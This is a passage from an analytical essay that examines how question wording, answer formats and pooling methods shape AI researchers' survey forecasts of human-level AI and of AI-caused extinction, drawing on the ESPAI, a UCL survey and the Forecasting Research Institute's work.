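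Others may have read FAOL as requiring adoption, despite the instruction. "Full automation of labor" sounds like something that happens to an economy, whereas "high-level machine intelligence" sounds like a property of a machine. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests that respondents may expect people to bar AI from at least one job, which would delay full automation indefinitely. Yet in 2016 the median respondent thought machines had an even chance of being able to replace truck drivers in ten years and retail salespeople in 13.5. Those would be very bold forecasts of when shops and haulage firms would actually replace their staff, so most respondents seem to have understood that the questions about single jobs were about feasibility.

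People may also take a "task" to be something narrow and well specified, while an occupation includes deciding what needs doing. One of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey was to carry out a machine-learning study from a one-sentence research question and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. Respondents put the 50% date for this 19 years away, sooner than HLMI, but expected the occupation of AI researcher to become automatable well after HLMI. Part of the difference between the task and the occupation is reasonable, since researchers also choose their questions, supervise students and argue for funding. But HLMI covers those tasks as well, so respondents who considered them when answering about AI researchers should also have considered them for HLMI.

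The order of the questions could explain why the HLMI and FAOL forecasts differ. Just before the FAOL question, respondents name the hardest job they can think of and estimate when it will be automated. Many seem to have then given much the same answer for all occupations. In 2016 the median wait for a 50% chance was 100 years for the self-chosen job and 90 years for all occupations, which is slightly incoherent because all occupations include that job. The two forecasts also moved together between 2022 and 2023, when the expected wait in the fixed-probabilities format fell by about 32 years for the self-chosen job and 38 years for FAOL. Respondents to the HLMI question had no such prompt. In the 2022 questionnaire that question came first, several pages before the narrower tasks, so they had to imagine "every task" unaided and may have pictured fairly typical ones.

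This order effect doesn't show that the later date is wrong. A claim about every task depends on the hardest one, so a careful forecaster would look for hard cases before answering, and the FAOL block makes people do this. It might also make them dwell on one hard example and overestimate how long it will resist automation. The blogger thezvi recommends treating 2116 as "not meaningful" because researchers were probably thinking more clearly about HLMI. A date in the 2040s may well be closer to the truth, but the survey provides little evidence that the respondents who gave it had thought harder.

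Another weakness of the 2116 date is that it relies partly on extrapolation. Respondents in the fixed-years format answered about the next 50 years at most, and their median chance of FAOL by then was 10%. Their forecasts for the years after 2073 come entirely from extending a curve past their last answers.

The best explanation seems to be a narrower reading of "task" combined with the effect of naming a hard job, but nobody has tested it. The organisers could ask some respondents about FAOL without the preceding questions about jobs, and ask others to name the hardest task they can think of before answering about HLMI, while giving both groups the same instruction about disruption. If the gap closed, they would know which difference had caused it.

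Most readers see only the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Readers of those six would have no reason to suspect that a random group of the same researchers, asked about FAOL, gave a date 69 years later, or that Adamczewski's method of pooling answers to the two questions gives 2073.

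### Parts that arrive after the whole

Once HLMI exists, machines can do every task that human workers do. Yet the 2023 forecasts put three milestones after HLMI: automating the occupations of surgeon and AI researcher, and solving a long-standing mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Respondents put the 50% date for the mathematics problem 27 years away, compared with 24 years for HLMI.

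The mathematics problem is the weakest of these contradictions, because machines might be better than people at every task people can do and still fail at a problem no mathematician had solved. The three-year gap is also small enough to be partly due to chance. The contradictions involving surgeons and AI researchers are harder to explain away, because people already do those jobs. The AI researcher result also appeared in the first round, when the median time to a 50% chance was 50 years for that occupation and 40 years for HLMI.

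Because the groups were random samples of the same people, their average answers should be consistent, but they aren't. This doesn't prove that individual researchers contradicted themselves, since those who gave dates for surgeons and AI researchers had received the FAOL block instead of the HLMI question, and each respondent saw only four of the 39 tasks. The most likely reason for the inconsistency is that many respondents have no worked-out picture of the future to base dates on, so they construct an answer from whatever the question brings to mind.

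That also matters when the surveys are used more modestly, as reports of opinion. Adamczewski remarks that purists might call expert opinion on these questions "undefined or unstable", rather than say that experts disagree. The sentence "AI researchers expect an even chance of HLMI by 2047" suggests that they held this belief before anyone asked. It would be more accurate to say that this is their average answer to a question about tasks, asked in an equal mix of two formats.

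### A third estimate

The 2016 survey approached human-level AI in three ways, which AI Impacts explains was "to reduce noise from unknown framing biases". It asked about HLMI, about occupations, and about progress in respondents' own fields, from which a timeline could be projected. The third method came from the economist Robin Hanson. In 2023 its median projection was 19 years, far closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL.

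The median projection for respondents' own fields does not establish that the HLMI forecast is more reliable than the FAOL one. Grace and colleagues say it would arguably be surprising if most people's own fields were heading for human level much earlier or much later than AI as a whole. But the median describes a middling research area, while FAOL depends on the last occupation to be automated. Speech recognition could reach human level in 2042 and some occupation could remain unautomated until 2116 without any contradiction.

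The method is also sensitive to wording. Respondents estimate what fraction of the distance to human-level ability their field has covered, and a small change in that fraction can greatly change the forecast. If someone who has worked in a field for five years says it covered 20% of the distance in that time, the implied total is 25 years from start to finish. An answer of 10% implies 50 years. Few people are likely to have measured their field's progress well enough to choose between those answers.

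### Whether pooling the formats helps

Both formats of the HLMI question concern the same event, but their 50% dates are 17 years apart, so at least one of those dates must be off by at least 8.5 years.

The same argument works if we compare probabilities instead of treating each 50% date as a best guess at when HLMI will arrive. In 2023 the median respondent in one format thought HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while the median respondent in the other gave it a 30% chance. Whatever probability the evidence then supported, at least one of those answers was wrong by ten percentage points or more.

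Surveying more people would not reduce these errors. It would give a more precise estimate of the forecast each wording produces, but it would not show which wording produces more accurate forecasts.

Combining forecasts from the two formats can help only if one is too early and the other too late. The table shows how far off each forecast would be for three possible waits.

| True wait for HLMI | Error of fixed probabilities (17 years) | Error of fixed years (34 years) | Error of the combined forecast (24 years) |
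|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7 | 24 | 14 |
| 25 years | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 60 years | 43 | 26 | 36 |

If the true wait is 25 years, the combined forecast is nearly perfect and much better than the forecast from either format alone. If the true wait is 10 or 60 years, the combined forecast is better than one format's and worse than the other's. Combining them is then a sensible way to avoid relying on the worse format, but it removes none of the error they share.

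The experiment measures the gap between the two formats' forecasts but can't show where the true dates fall relative to them. The midpoint isn't necessarily more accurate than either forecast. Respondents in both groups had read the same papers and lived through the same year of news, so if those had misled them, the forecasts could easily be both too late or both too early. The narrower tasks could provide better evidence, since the organisers asked about every one of them in both formats. As machines reach those milestones, researchers can check whether the true dates tend to fall between the two forecasts and, if not, which format comes closer.

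## How wording changes the catastrophe probabilities

Rewording the ESPAI's question about human-level AI moves the forecast dates by decades. The probabilities of catastrophe varied much less across the four questions in the 2023 survey, with a median of 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. But the four questions have a lot in common, and in a separate study that changed how people gave their answers, the median fell by a factor of several hundred thousand.

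### The four questions

Besides the question about five long-run outcomes of HLMI, every respondent received one of three randomly assigned questions that ask directly about extinction. The general version asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The loss-of-control version replaces "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year version adds a 100-year limit to the general one.

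| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five outcomes ("extremely bad") | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

For the three direct questions, Grace and colleagues report the share of people who answered "greater than" 10% in one passage, but "at least" 10% elsewhere. "At least" must be right, because if 51% of a group had answered above 10%, the group's median could not be 10%.

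Respondents disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. The middle half of the answers to the general question spans 19 percentage points, so a quarter of respondents answered 19% or more. The span is 29 points for the loss-of-control question.

### How well the answers agree

Grace and colleagues conclude that the similarity of the answers across questions, survey rounds and groups of respondents "appears to be robust evidence" that most AI researchers see a nontrivial risk. AI Impacts also argues that a catastrophe within 100 years and a catastrophe through loss of control are both kinds of catastrophe, so if random groups give each of these at least 5%, the whole population must give at least 5% to a catastrophe of any kind at any time.

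Respondents did follow this logic when the question set a deadline. Fewer of them gave a probability of 10% or more to a catastrophe within 100 years (41%) than to one at any time (47%). This suggests that they read the question and thought about what it covered.

Losing control of AI systems is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Someone could also deliberately use an obedient system to make a weapon. The question about extinction from loss of control should therefore have drawn answers no higher than the general question about extinction from AI advances. But 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% for loss of control, compared with 47% for the general question.

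Chance could account for a gap of four percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two independent shares is

√(0.47 × 0.53/1,321 + 0.51 × 0.49/661) ≈ 0.024

so the gap is about 1.7 standard errors. If the two wordings made no difference, a gap at least this large in one direction or the other would still turn up about one time in eleven. On this evidence alone, it would be rash to say that respondents contradicted themselves.

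The means give stronger evidence of a wording effect. They differ by 3.2 points, or about 2.7 standard errors, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The 2022 survey also had a higher mean for loss of control (20.5%) than for the general question (15.7%), though each group had only about 150 people. The effect is therefore probably real but modest. Psychologists have long known that people can find a specific story more likely than the broader category that contains it, because the story is easier to picture, and an AI system escaping human control is a familiar story.

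This modest effect looks large in the medians, since 10% is twice 5%. Few people choose anything between 5% and 10%, so a shift from 47% to 51% in the share answering at least 10% was enough to double the median. Round-number answers can also make medians look steadier than opinions are, because the median stays at 5% when that share rises from 38% to 47%.

The five-outcome question and the general question both have a median answer of 5%, but their means are 9% and 16.2% respectively. This difference is far too large to be chance. The five-outcome question should have the higher mean, because it assumes that HLMI will exist and because "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and disempowerment. A respondent could consistently give a higher answer to the general question if they expected weaker AI to end humanity before HLMI arrives, but this would explain the gap only if respondents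 put the chance of that at 7% or more on average. Some may also have thought that people could lose power permanently without the outcome being extremely bad.

The layout of the question seems a likelier cause. Someone who divides 100% among five outcomes has to consider how much to give the other four, including two good ones, while someone asked only for the probability of catastrophe isn't reminded of the alternatives. If this is the cause, the mean depends partly on how many other outcomes the organisers listed.

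Whether researchers appear to have become less worried between 2022 and 2023 also depends on the question. The mean for extremely bad outcomes on the five-outcome question fell by five points, while the mean for the general extinction question went from 15.7% to 16.2%. The standard error of the second change is about two points, so sampling error is very unlikely to have hidden a five-point fall.

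Some wording changes had no detectable effect. In 2023 the organisers asked a group of respondents to rate the priority of safety research, and gave half of them an extra example of such research, on reducing bias in AI models. The two halves' ratings did not differ significantly.

These checks support the claim of robustness as a description of opinion, but they don't show whether the majority is right. On each of the four questions, a majority of respondents gave a probability of at least 5%, so the result doesn't depend on any single phrase. AI Impacts' logical step is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that people give part of a risk no higher a probability than the whole, and respondents' answers about loss of control violate this assumption.

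### Distortions that all four questions share

Survey organisers can't detect a distortion shared by all their questions by comparing the answers, however many similar wordings they try. Similarly, weighing a parcel repeatedly on a scale that reads two kilos heavy doesn't reveal the error. Suppose the typical answer to each question is what respondents believe, plus a distortion c that all the questions cause, plus a distortion d specific to that question's wording. Subtracting one question's answer from another's removes both the belief and c, leaving only the difference between the two values of d.

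All four questions ask for a percentage, which might cause a distortion of that kind. An empty box followed by a percentage sign encourages people to enter a whole number between 0 and 100, and the smallest one above zero is 1. Someone who thinks the chance is one in 100,000 would have to type 0.001, which hardly anyone writes in daily life. People mostly see percentages used for things like elections and rain, where the chances are neither tiny nor overwhelming, while odds such as "one in a million" are used for lotteries and lightning.

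This matters more because few people have a definite number in mind before they are asked, even among those who talk about the subject in public. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the danger at 10–20%, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him as saying that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". A gut feeling that something is unlikely but worth worrying about doesn't correspond to any particular probability, so the person has to find a number that seems to fit, and the numbers that come to mind may depend on the question's format.

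The three direct questions also combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". AI Impacts says the organisers wanted to include futures that effectively end humanity even if some people survive. But readers can't tell from the answers how much of the 5% is extinction. Someone who gives extinction 4.5% and disempowerment 0.5% would write 5%, and so would someone who gives the reverse. AI Impacts lists this among the survey's most serious weaknesses and says there is some evidence that the share for literal extinction is low, because some respondents wrote comments about other outcomes. It also suspects that the two phrases bring different causes to mind.

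None of the four questions asks about extinction alone, so comparing them cannot separate its probability from that of the other outcomes they cover. In the five-outcome question, extinction is only an example. A headline that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore misstates what the organisers asked.

### Percentages against odds

The strongest evidence of a shared distortion comes from a study of the general public, which Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute describe in their 2023 report on the XPT. Grace and colleagues cite it as an extreme example of a framing effect. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI.

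In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then estimated the risks again by filling in the X in "1 in X".

| Risk by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, after the examples | Ratio |
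|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The two medians differ by a factor of about 600,000. Whatever the true risk from AI is, at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of about 775 or more, the square root of 600,000. The choice of format therefore matters greatly for a policy that depends on expected deaths. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and a chance of 1 in 30 million means about 270.

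The graduates' relative judgements changed much less. Going by the medians, AI accounted for two-fifths of the total extinction risk when they answered in percentages and half when they answered in odds. They seem to have had a fairly stable sense of how large the AI risk was compared with the others, but almost no sense of its absolute size. The absolute size is mainly what makes a probability of catastrophe useful to a government.

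The study can't show what caused the drop, because the follow-up both added a list of examples and asked for answers as odds. The examples may have reminded people how small a probability can be, or pulled their answers towards the probabilities of the rare events on the list. The odds format may have caused most of the drop on its own, since it is easy to type a few more zeros after "1 in".

The result doesn't show that the lower answers are better, and there is some reason to think they are much too low. Mammal species typically last about a million years, and a species with that lifespan has about a 1 in 13,000 chance of dying out in any 78-year period, roughly the time that remained until 2100. The graduates put the chance of human extinction from all causes, including nuclear war and engineered diseases, at 1 in 15 million, which is more than a thousand times lower. The comparison is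 rough because humans are far more numerous and widespread than most mammals, but so much confidence in human survival would still be hard to justify.

Karger does not claim to know which format is right. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

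### Grace's replies

If AI researchers respond to the formats as the graduates did, the ESPAI's 5% might reflect a belief thousands of times smaller. Grace argues in AI Impacts' FAQ that this is unlikely to be a big problem.

One argument is that rounding would not produce 5%. A person who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%. This works well against the idea that respondents have a tiny number in mind and round it up, but less well if they have no number in mind and choose one that sounds suitably small. The graduates' results also count against the argument, since their median for extinction from any cause was exactly 5% in the percentage format and 1 in 15 million in the other.

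Grace also argues that even if people who answered 5% meant less than 1%, many others gave answers such as 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if these too were confused attempts to write something minuscule. This is persuasive about the people who gave high answers, who almost certainly believe that the risk is substantial. But it supports the mean much better than the median. On the general question, 53% of respondents answered below 10%. If all of them meant something negligible, and everyone else meant exactly what they wrote, the mean would still be above 10%, but the median would be negligible.

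Grace finds it implausible that the true distribution would have many people above 10% and few around 5%. Such a split is conceivable, since the experts in Field's survey who saw AI as a controllable tool might well consider the risk negligible, but it seems unlikely that everyone who wrote 5% shares that view. The real median could plausibly be somewhat lower than 5%, though there is no direct evidence that it is thousands of times lower.

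A further reply is that if the effect is real and lasting, people who think more about AI risk should come across other rare events and lower their estimates. In the ESPAI, those who had thought a lot about the subject gave higher estimates, though this may be partly because worried people think about it more. Reading about AI also isn't much like studying a list of lightning deaths and presidential births. The comparison shows that the 5% median isn't just a beginner's mistake that people correct with ordinary reflection, but it can't show how the same people would answer in odds.

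Grace and colleagues also suggest that expertise in AI and quantitative training may make researchers less susceptible than the public. That is plausible, and the effect could well be a hundred times weaker than it was among the graduates, but it would still divide the median by 6,000. Despite the same training, researchers gave HLMI dates 17 years apart in two formats that should have matched.

Finally, AI Impacts knows of only one study that has observed the effect, and argues that even if others confirm it, the new answers might be no more reliable than the usual ones. Both are good reasons not to replace 5% with 1 in 30 million, but neither is a reason to trust 5%. If two formats produce wildly different answers and nobody knows which format is better, both answers are in doubt.

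The organisers could settle much of this in their next survey by dividing respondents into four equal groups. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in odds, and one of each pair would see the examples first. If about 2,650 people finished the survey, as in 2023, each group would have around 660 members, as many as received the loss-of-control question. The results would show whether the wording affects AI researchers' answers, and whether the examples or the odds are responsible. If all four groups gave medians near 5%, the figure would be much more credible as a report of what researchers believe.

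### Whether the questions presuppose the danger

Some researchers object to the subject of the questions more than to their format. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questionnaire and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every AI researcher accepts. He said that almost any answer to such questions could support alarming conclusions.

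The survey by University College London (UCL) confirms that many researchers don't take human-level AI for granted. In it, 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and 24% disagreed (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). O'Donovan and colleagues share some of Dietterich's dissatisfaction with the ESPAI. They think asking researchers for probabilities of extinction treats them as having special knowledge of the future and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

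The ESPAI's results count against part of Dietterich's objection. Only the five-outcome question assumes that HLMI will exist, and respondents gave higher answers to the three direct questions, so the assumption doesn't seem to explain the 5% median. The five-outcome question is also balanced. It offers both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome, and the median respondent gave the good one twice the probability. Respondents could answer zero, and 36% did so for at least one of the two extremes.

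Merely mentioning extinction may also make it seem more likely, and this is harder to rule out. People can infer from a question about a danger that sensible people take it seriously. The organisers reduced this effect for half of the respondents by asking them about everyday problems, such as misinformation and inequality, before mentioning extinction. But everyone had read about extinction by the time they gave a probability for it, so comparing the four questions can't isolate the effect of mentioning it.

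Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey but later regretted it, complaining to Scientific American that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, how capable the AI would be or when it would exist. Vague questions let respondents imagine different things, but more detail would not necessarily have lowered the answers. The loss-of-control question comes closest to naming a mechanism, and it drew the highest answers of the four questions. A better test would be to ask respondents for the chance of each step, such as losing control of a system and failing to contain it, and then multiply those chances.

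Critics have also pointed out that some of AI Impacts' funders have supported campaigns on existential risk. That might help explain why the survey covers the subject, but it doesn't show that the wording raises the answers. Grace defends the questions by saying that people need to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. This is a good reason to ask about extinction, but it doesn't address Dietterich's other point, that most respondents don't do a careful risk analysis and that anyone who wants useful answers should pay for research into each risk and benefit.

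### Asking researchers what worries them most

The UCL survey let researchers name a danger themselves instead of suggesting one. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a large preprint server since 2020. They offered no payment and analysed 4,260 completed questionnaires from people working in 92 countries. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and left a blank space for the answer.

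The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. The table shows the most common categories and those closest to the ESPAI's extinction questions.

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
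| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that only 3% of AI researchers prioritise existential risks, despite the prominence of such risks in the media and in policy. That figure depends partly on how the team defined its categories. A worry about AI escaping human control could easily go under "alignment and control", and losing human agency has its own category. The three categories together make up 8.4%, if no answer fell into more than one. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, accepts in Responsible AI UK's account that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group worried about controlling future AI. Even 8.4% is a small minority, though, so the broad finding doesn't depend on the exact boundaries between categories.

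The 3% in this finding and the ESPAI's 5% measure different things, so both can be accurate, although they are sometimes treated as conflicting. The 5% is the probability that the median respondent gave to an event, while the 3% is the share of people who named the event as their greatest worry. A ranking of worries is compatible with almost any median probability. Suppose every researcher put the chance of extinction at 5% and also thought it nearly certain that AI would flood the internet with lies. They might all name misinformation, and the share naming existential risk would be zero. Or suppose 3% of researchers were sure that AI would kill everyone and the rest were sure that it wouldn't. The share would then be 3%, but the median probability would be zero.

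The ESPAI provides direct evidence that the two results can coexist. It also asked 1,345 of its respondents how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Misinformation came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. When Grace and colleagues ordered the scenarios by degree of concern, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh. The population of researchers that gave a median of 5% for extinction therefore ranked the dangers much as the UCL respondents did.

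Worry also isn't proportional to probability. About one in a hundred Americans eventually dies in a road accident, but few would name this as their greatest worry. People tend to worry about harms they can already see or might be able to do something about. Of the UCL respondents, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Someone can hold that view and still think there is a 5% chance of disaster, as 48% of the optimists in the ESPAI did.

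The UCL result raises some doubt about how firmly people hold the 5%. A 5% chance of losing eight billion lives amounts to 400 million expected deaths, more than any plausible toll from misinformation or unemployment. If researchers believed the figure as an engineer believes a measured failure rate, and ranked dangers by expected harm, many more than 3% should have named existential risk without prompting. Most people don't rank their worries by expected harm, so this is only weak evidence.

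## How the answers are combined into one number

The same answers can produce very different headline numbers, depending on how the organisers combine them. Suppose five researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The median is 5% and the mean is 13.2%. Another common rule, the geometric mean of odds, gives about 3.5%.

### Median, mean and odds

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. To find the geometric mean of five odds, multiply them together and take the fifth root:

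(0.0010 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.111 × 1)^(1/5) ≈ 0.036

Odds of 0.036 correspond to a probability of about 3.5%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that taking the geometric mean of the odds is equivalent to averaging their logarithms, or log-odds. On the log-odds scale, 0.1% and 1% are as far apart as 5% and 35%, so very low answers have a lot of influence. The table shows how each aggregate changes if one of the five researchers gives a more extreme answer.

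| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 5% | 13.2% | 3.5% |
| Lowest answer falls to 0.0001% | 5% | 13.2% | 0.9% |
| Highest answer rises to 90% | 5% | 21.2% | 5.3% |

The right rule depends on how the answers are related. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026), the mean is correct when exactly one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. If a claim about "Cambridge" has a 30% chance of being true of the English city and an 80% chance of being true of the American one, and both cities are equally likely to be meant, the overall chance is 55%. The geometric mean of odds is correct when forecasters all repeat the same evidence, or when each of two forecasters reports log-odds twice as large as their separate evidence justifies.

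Multiplying forecasters' odds is the right way to combine them if the forecasters have independent evidence and started from even odds. Under those conditions, two forecasts of 80% combine to 94%. But if ten AI researchers each give a 5% chance of catastrophe, multiplying their odds produces a chance of about one in six trillion. That figure isn't credible, because the researchers have read much of the same evidence and had no reason to start from even odds.

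The choice between the mean and the geometric mean of odds is controversial even when there are only two answers to combine. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another, and doesn't know which to trust. The mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If the more optimistic expert had said 0.1%, the mean would fall only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall to 1.0%. Adamczewski finds this sensitivity appealing in theory but advises using the geometric mean of odds only if extreme answers should be taken at face value.

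That is doubtful for the ESPAI, where few people would type a probability such as 0.001%. Many would probably enter 0 instead, and a single 0 makes the geometric mean of odds 0, regardless of the other answers. Replacing each 0 with a small number avoids this, but the result then depends on the number chosen. If a tenth of respondents answered 0, replacing their answers with 0.001% instead of 0.1% would cut the pooled odds by more than a third.

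The 2023 ESPAI reports a median of 5% and a mean of 9% for the probability of extremely bad outcomes. The mean suits someone who wants to calculate expected harm and thinks any respondent might be right, but a few careless high answers can raise it a lot. In a sample of forecasting-tournament data with thirty forecasts per question, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that the median generally did better than the mean, which is consistent with its being less sensitive to outliers. Researchers could check those forecasts against what happened, but nobody can yet say whether the ESPAI's high answers are mistakes.

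The median leaves out a lot when opinion is split. If 51 researchers out of 100 put the risk at 1% and the other 49 put it at 40%, the median is 1% and the mean is about 20%. If two people then moved from 1% to 40%, the median would jump to 40%, while the mean would rise by less than one percentage point. In the 2023 survey, 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. If everyone in that 38% had answered 90%, the median would still have been 5%, but the mean would have been at least 35%.

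Medians also need not add up to 100%. Each respondent's probabilities for the five outcomes of HLMI total 100%, and so do the means. But Grace and colleagues list the medians from Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey as 20%, 27%, 16%, 10% and 2%, which total 75%. Using these medians as the crowd's probabilities, including the 2% for an extremely bad outcome, therefore leaves a quarter of the probability unassigned.

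### From three answers to a curve

The timeline forecasts need more processing, because each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and half the respondents answer in a different format from the rest. The organisers of the 2023 survey proceeded as follows:

1. They cleaned the answers. They removed those that were incomplete, contained no usable number or had probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible for the chance that something has happened by a given date. This affected at most 8% of the 17,793 answers. They also replaced "never" with 100 million years.
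2. They fitted a curve to each person's three points. It came from the gamma distribution, a family of curves often used for waiting times, and gave that person's probability for every future year.
3. They averaged the curves. For each year, they took the mean of all the respondents' probabilities.

The published 50% date is the year when this average curve reaches 50%, not the average of the dates people gave. If half the respondents were sure that HLMI would arrive by 2030 and the other half were sure it never would, the average curve would reach 50% in 2030 and stay there.

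Grace and colleagues replaced "never" with 100 million years and report that the results were insensitive to the exact value. This is because they averaged probabilities rather than years. Someone who expects to wait 100 million years adds almost nothing to the probability for 2100, and the same would be true of a billion years. If they had averaged the years, a few "never" answers would have dominated the result. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years. Fewer than one "never" in a hundred answers would be enough to produce that mean.

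The curve fitting is less defensible for individuals. A gamma distribution has two parameters, so it can pass through two of a person's points but not usually all three. Adamczewski found very poor fits for more than 15% of the answers. One respondent put the chance at 90% after 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The organisers chose each curve to minimise the squared errors in probability. Under this method, that gap counts as fairly small, even though it reduces the chance of the event not happening by then from one in ten to one in 5,000. These distortions hardly affect the average curve, perhaps because most of the fits were acceptable.

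### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski made four changes in a reanalysis of the 2023 data. He used more flexible curves that pass through all three points. He took the median of the respondents' probabilities for each year instead of the mean. He combined the answers about HLMI and FAOL into a single forecast, and he showed the range of individual opinion around it. *Experts’ AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* dates the reanalysis to 16 December 2024.

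To combine the two questions, he pooled all the answers before aggregating them. More people had answered about HLMI than about FAOL, so he drew repeatedly from the FAOL answers until both questions had equal weight. The table compares the result with his reproduction of the organisers' method. His reproduction gives a 50% date for FAOL of 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.

| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
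|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, organisers' method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, organisers' method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 50% date is 26 years later than in the familiar HLMI forecast. Adamczewski reports that his other changes give very similar 50% dates when he analyses each question separately, so nearly all of the difference comes from including the FAOL question, which most writers had ignored, and giving it equal weight. The later date therefore isn't a new finding about what respondents believed.

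Using the median makes more difference to the other dates. The combined forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than the forecast for either question alone, which a mean of the two could never do. By 2110 the organisers' curves give an 80% chance of HLMI and a 50% chance of FAOL, so an equally weighted mean would be only 65%. In the near future, the median instead lowers the forecast. The same mean would be above 35% by 2051, but the median curve reaches only 20% in 2048.

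Respondents are deeply divided about FAOL. One large group puts the chance of it happening by 2080 or by 2100 near zero, and another puts it near 100%. The mean falls between the groups, while the median moves from one towards the other as the balance of opinion shifts. The median therefore gives a more confident forecast than the mean, with less probability on very early and very late dates, even though the respondents themselves are no more confident.

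Adamczewski states how confident he is in each change. He says using the median has a high numerical impact, but his confidence that it is an improvement is "very low". He chose it mainly because it gives the same result whether one combines probabilities or years, and he calls the mean a reasonable option. He is highly confident in the flexible curves, but they make almost no difference. He has moderate confidence in combining the two questions, which he justifies by arguing that readers will remember a single headline anyway and would otherwise pick whichever date suits them.

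That is a sensible argument about communication, but it doesn't make 2073 more accurate. Adamczewski also recommends summarising the survey as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This conveys uncertainty better than a single year, but both dates depend heavily on using the median, the choice he trusts least.

He also tried the geometric mean of odds, but it worked only when he limited how extreme any probability could be, because for nearly every year many respondents' curves were practically at 0 or 1. The ordinary mean was roughly equivalent to a geometric mean of odds that treats every probability below 10% as 10% and every one above 90% as 90%. That discards a lot of information, and it is odd in a survey that asks half its respondents when the chance will reach 10% and 90%.

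Adamczewski's most useful change may be how he displays individual opinions, and he has very high confidence in it. For automation by 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. Earlier charts showed a few dozen individual curves and a narrow band for sampling error around the average curve. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart. AI Impacts recommended the reanalysis in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and plans to use his code for future rounds.

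### Extremizing

One proposed way to correct an average is extremizing, which usually means pushing it away from 50%, often by multiplying the average log-odds by a number greater than 1. Multiplying by 1.5 turns 70% into 78% and 5% into 1.2%. Tammet and colleagues cite two 2014 studies in which extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments.

The usual justification for pushing an average forecast away from 50% is that sensible forecasters are cautious because they know others may have evidence they lack. Averaging keeps that caution, even though the group has more evidence than any member. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, under its model, a small push is more likely to help than to harm when forecasters have different amounts of information.

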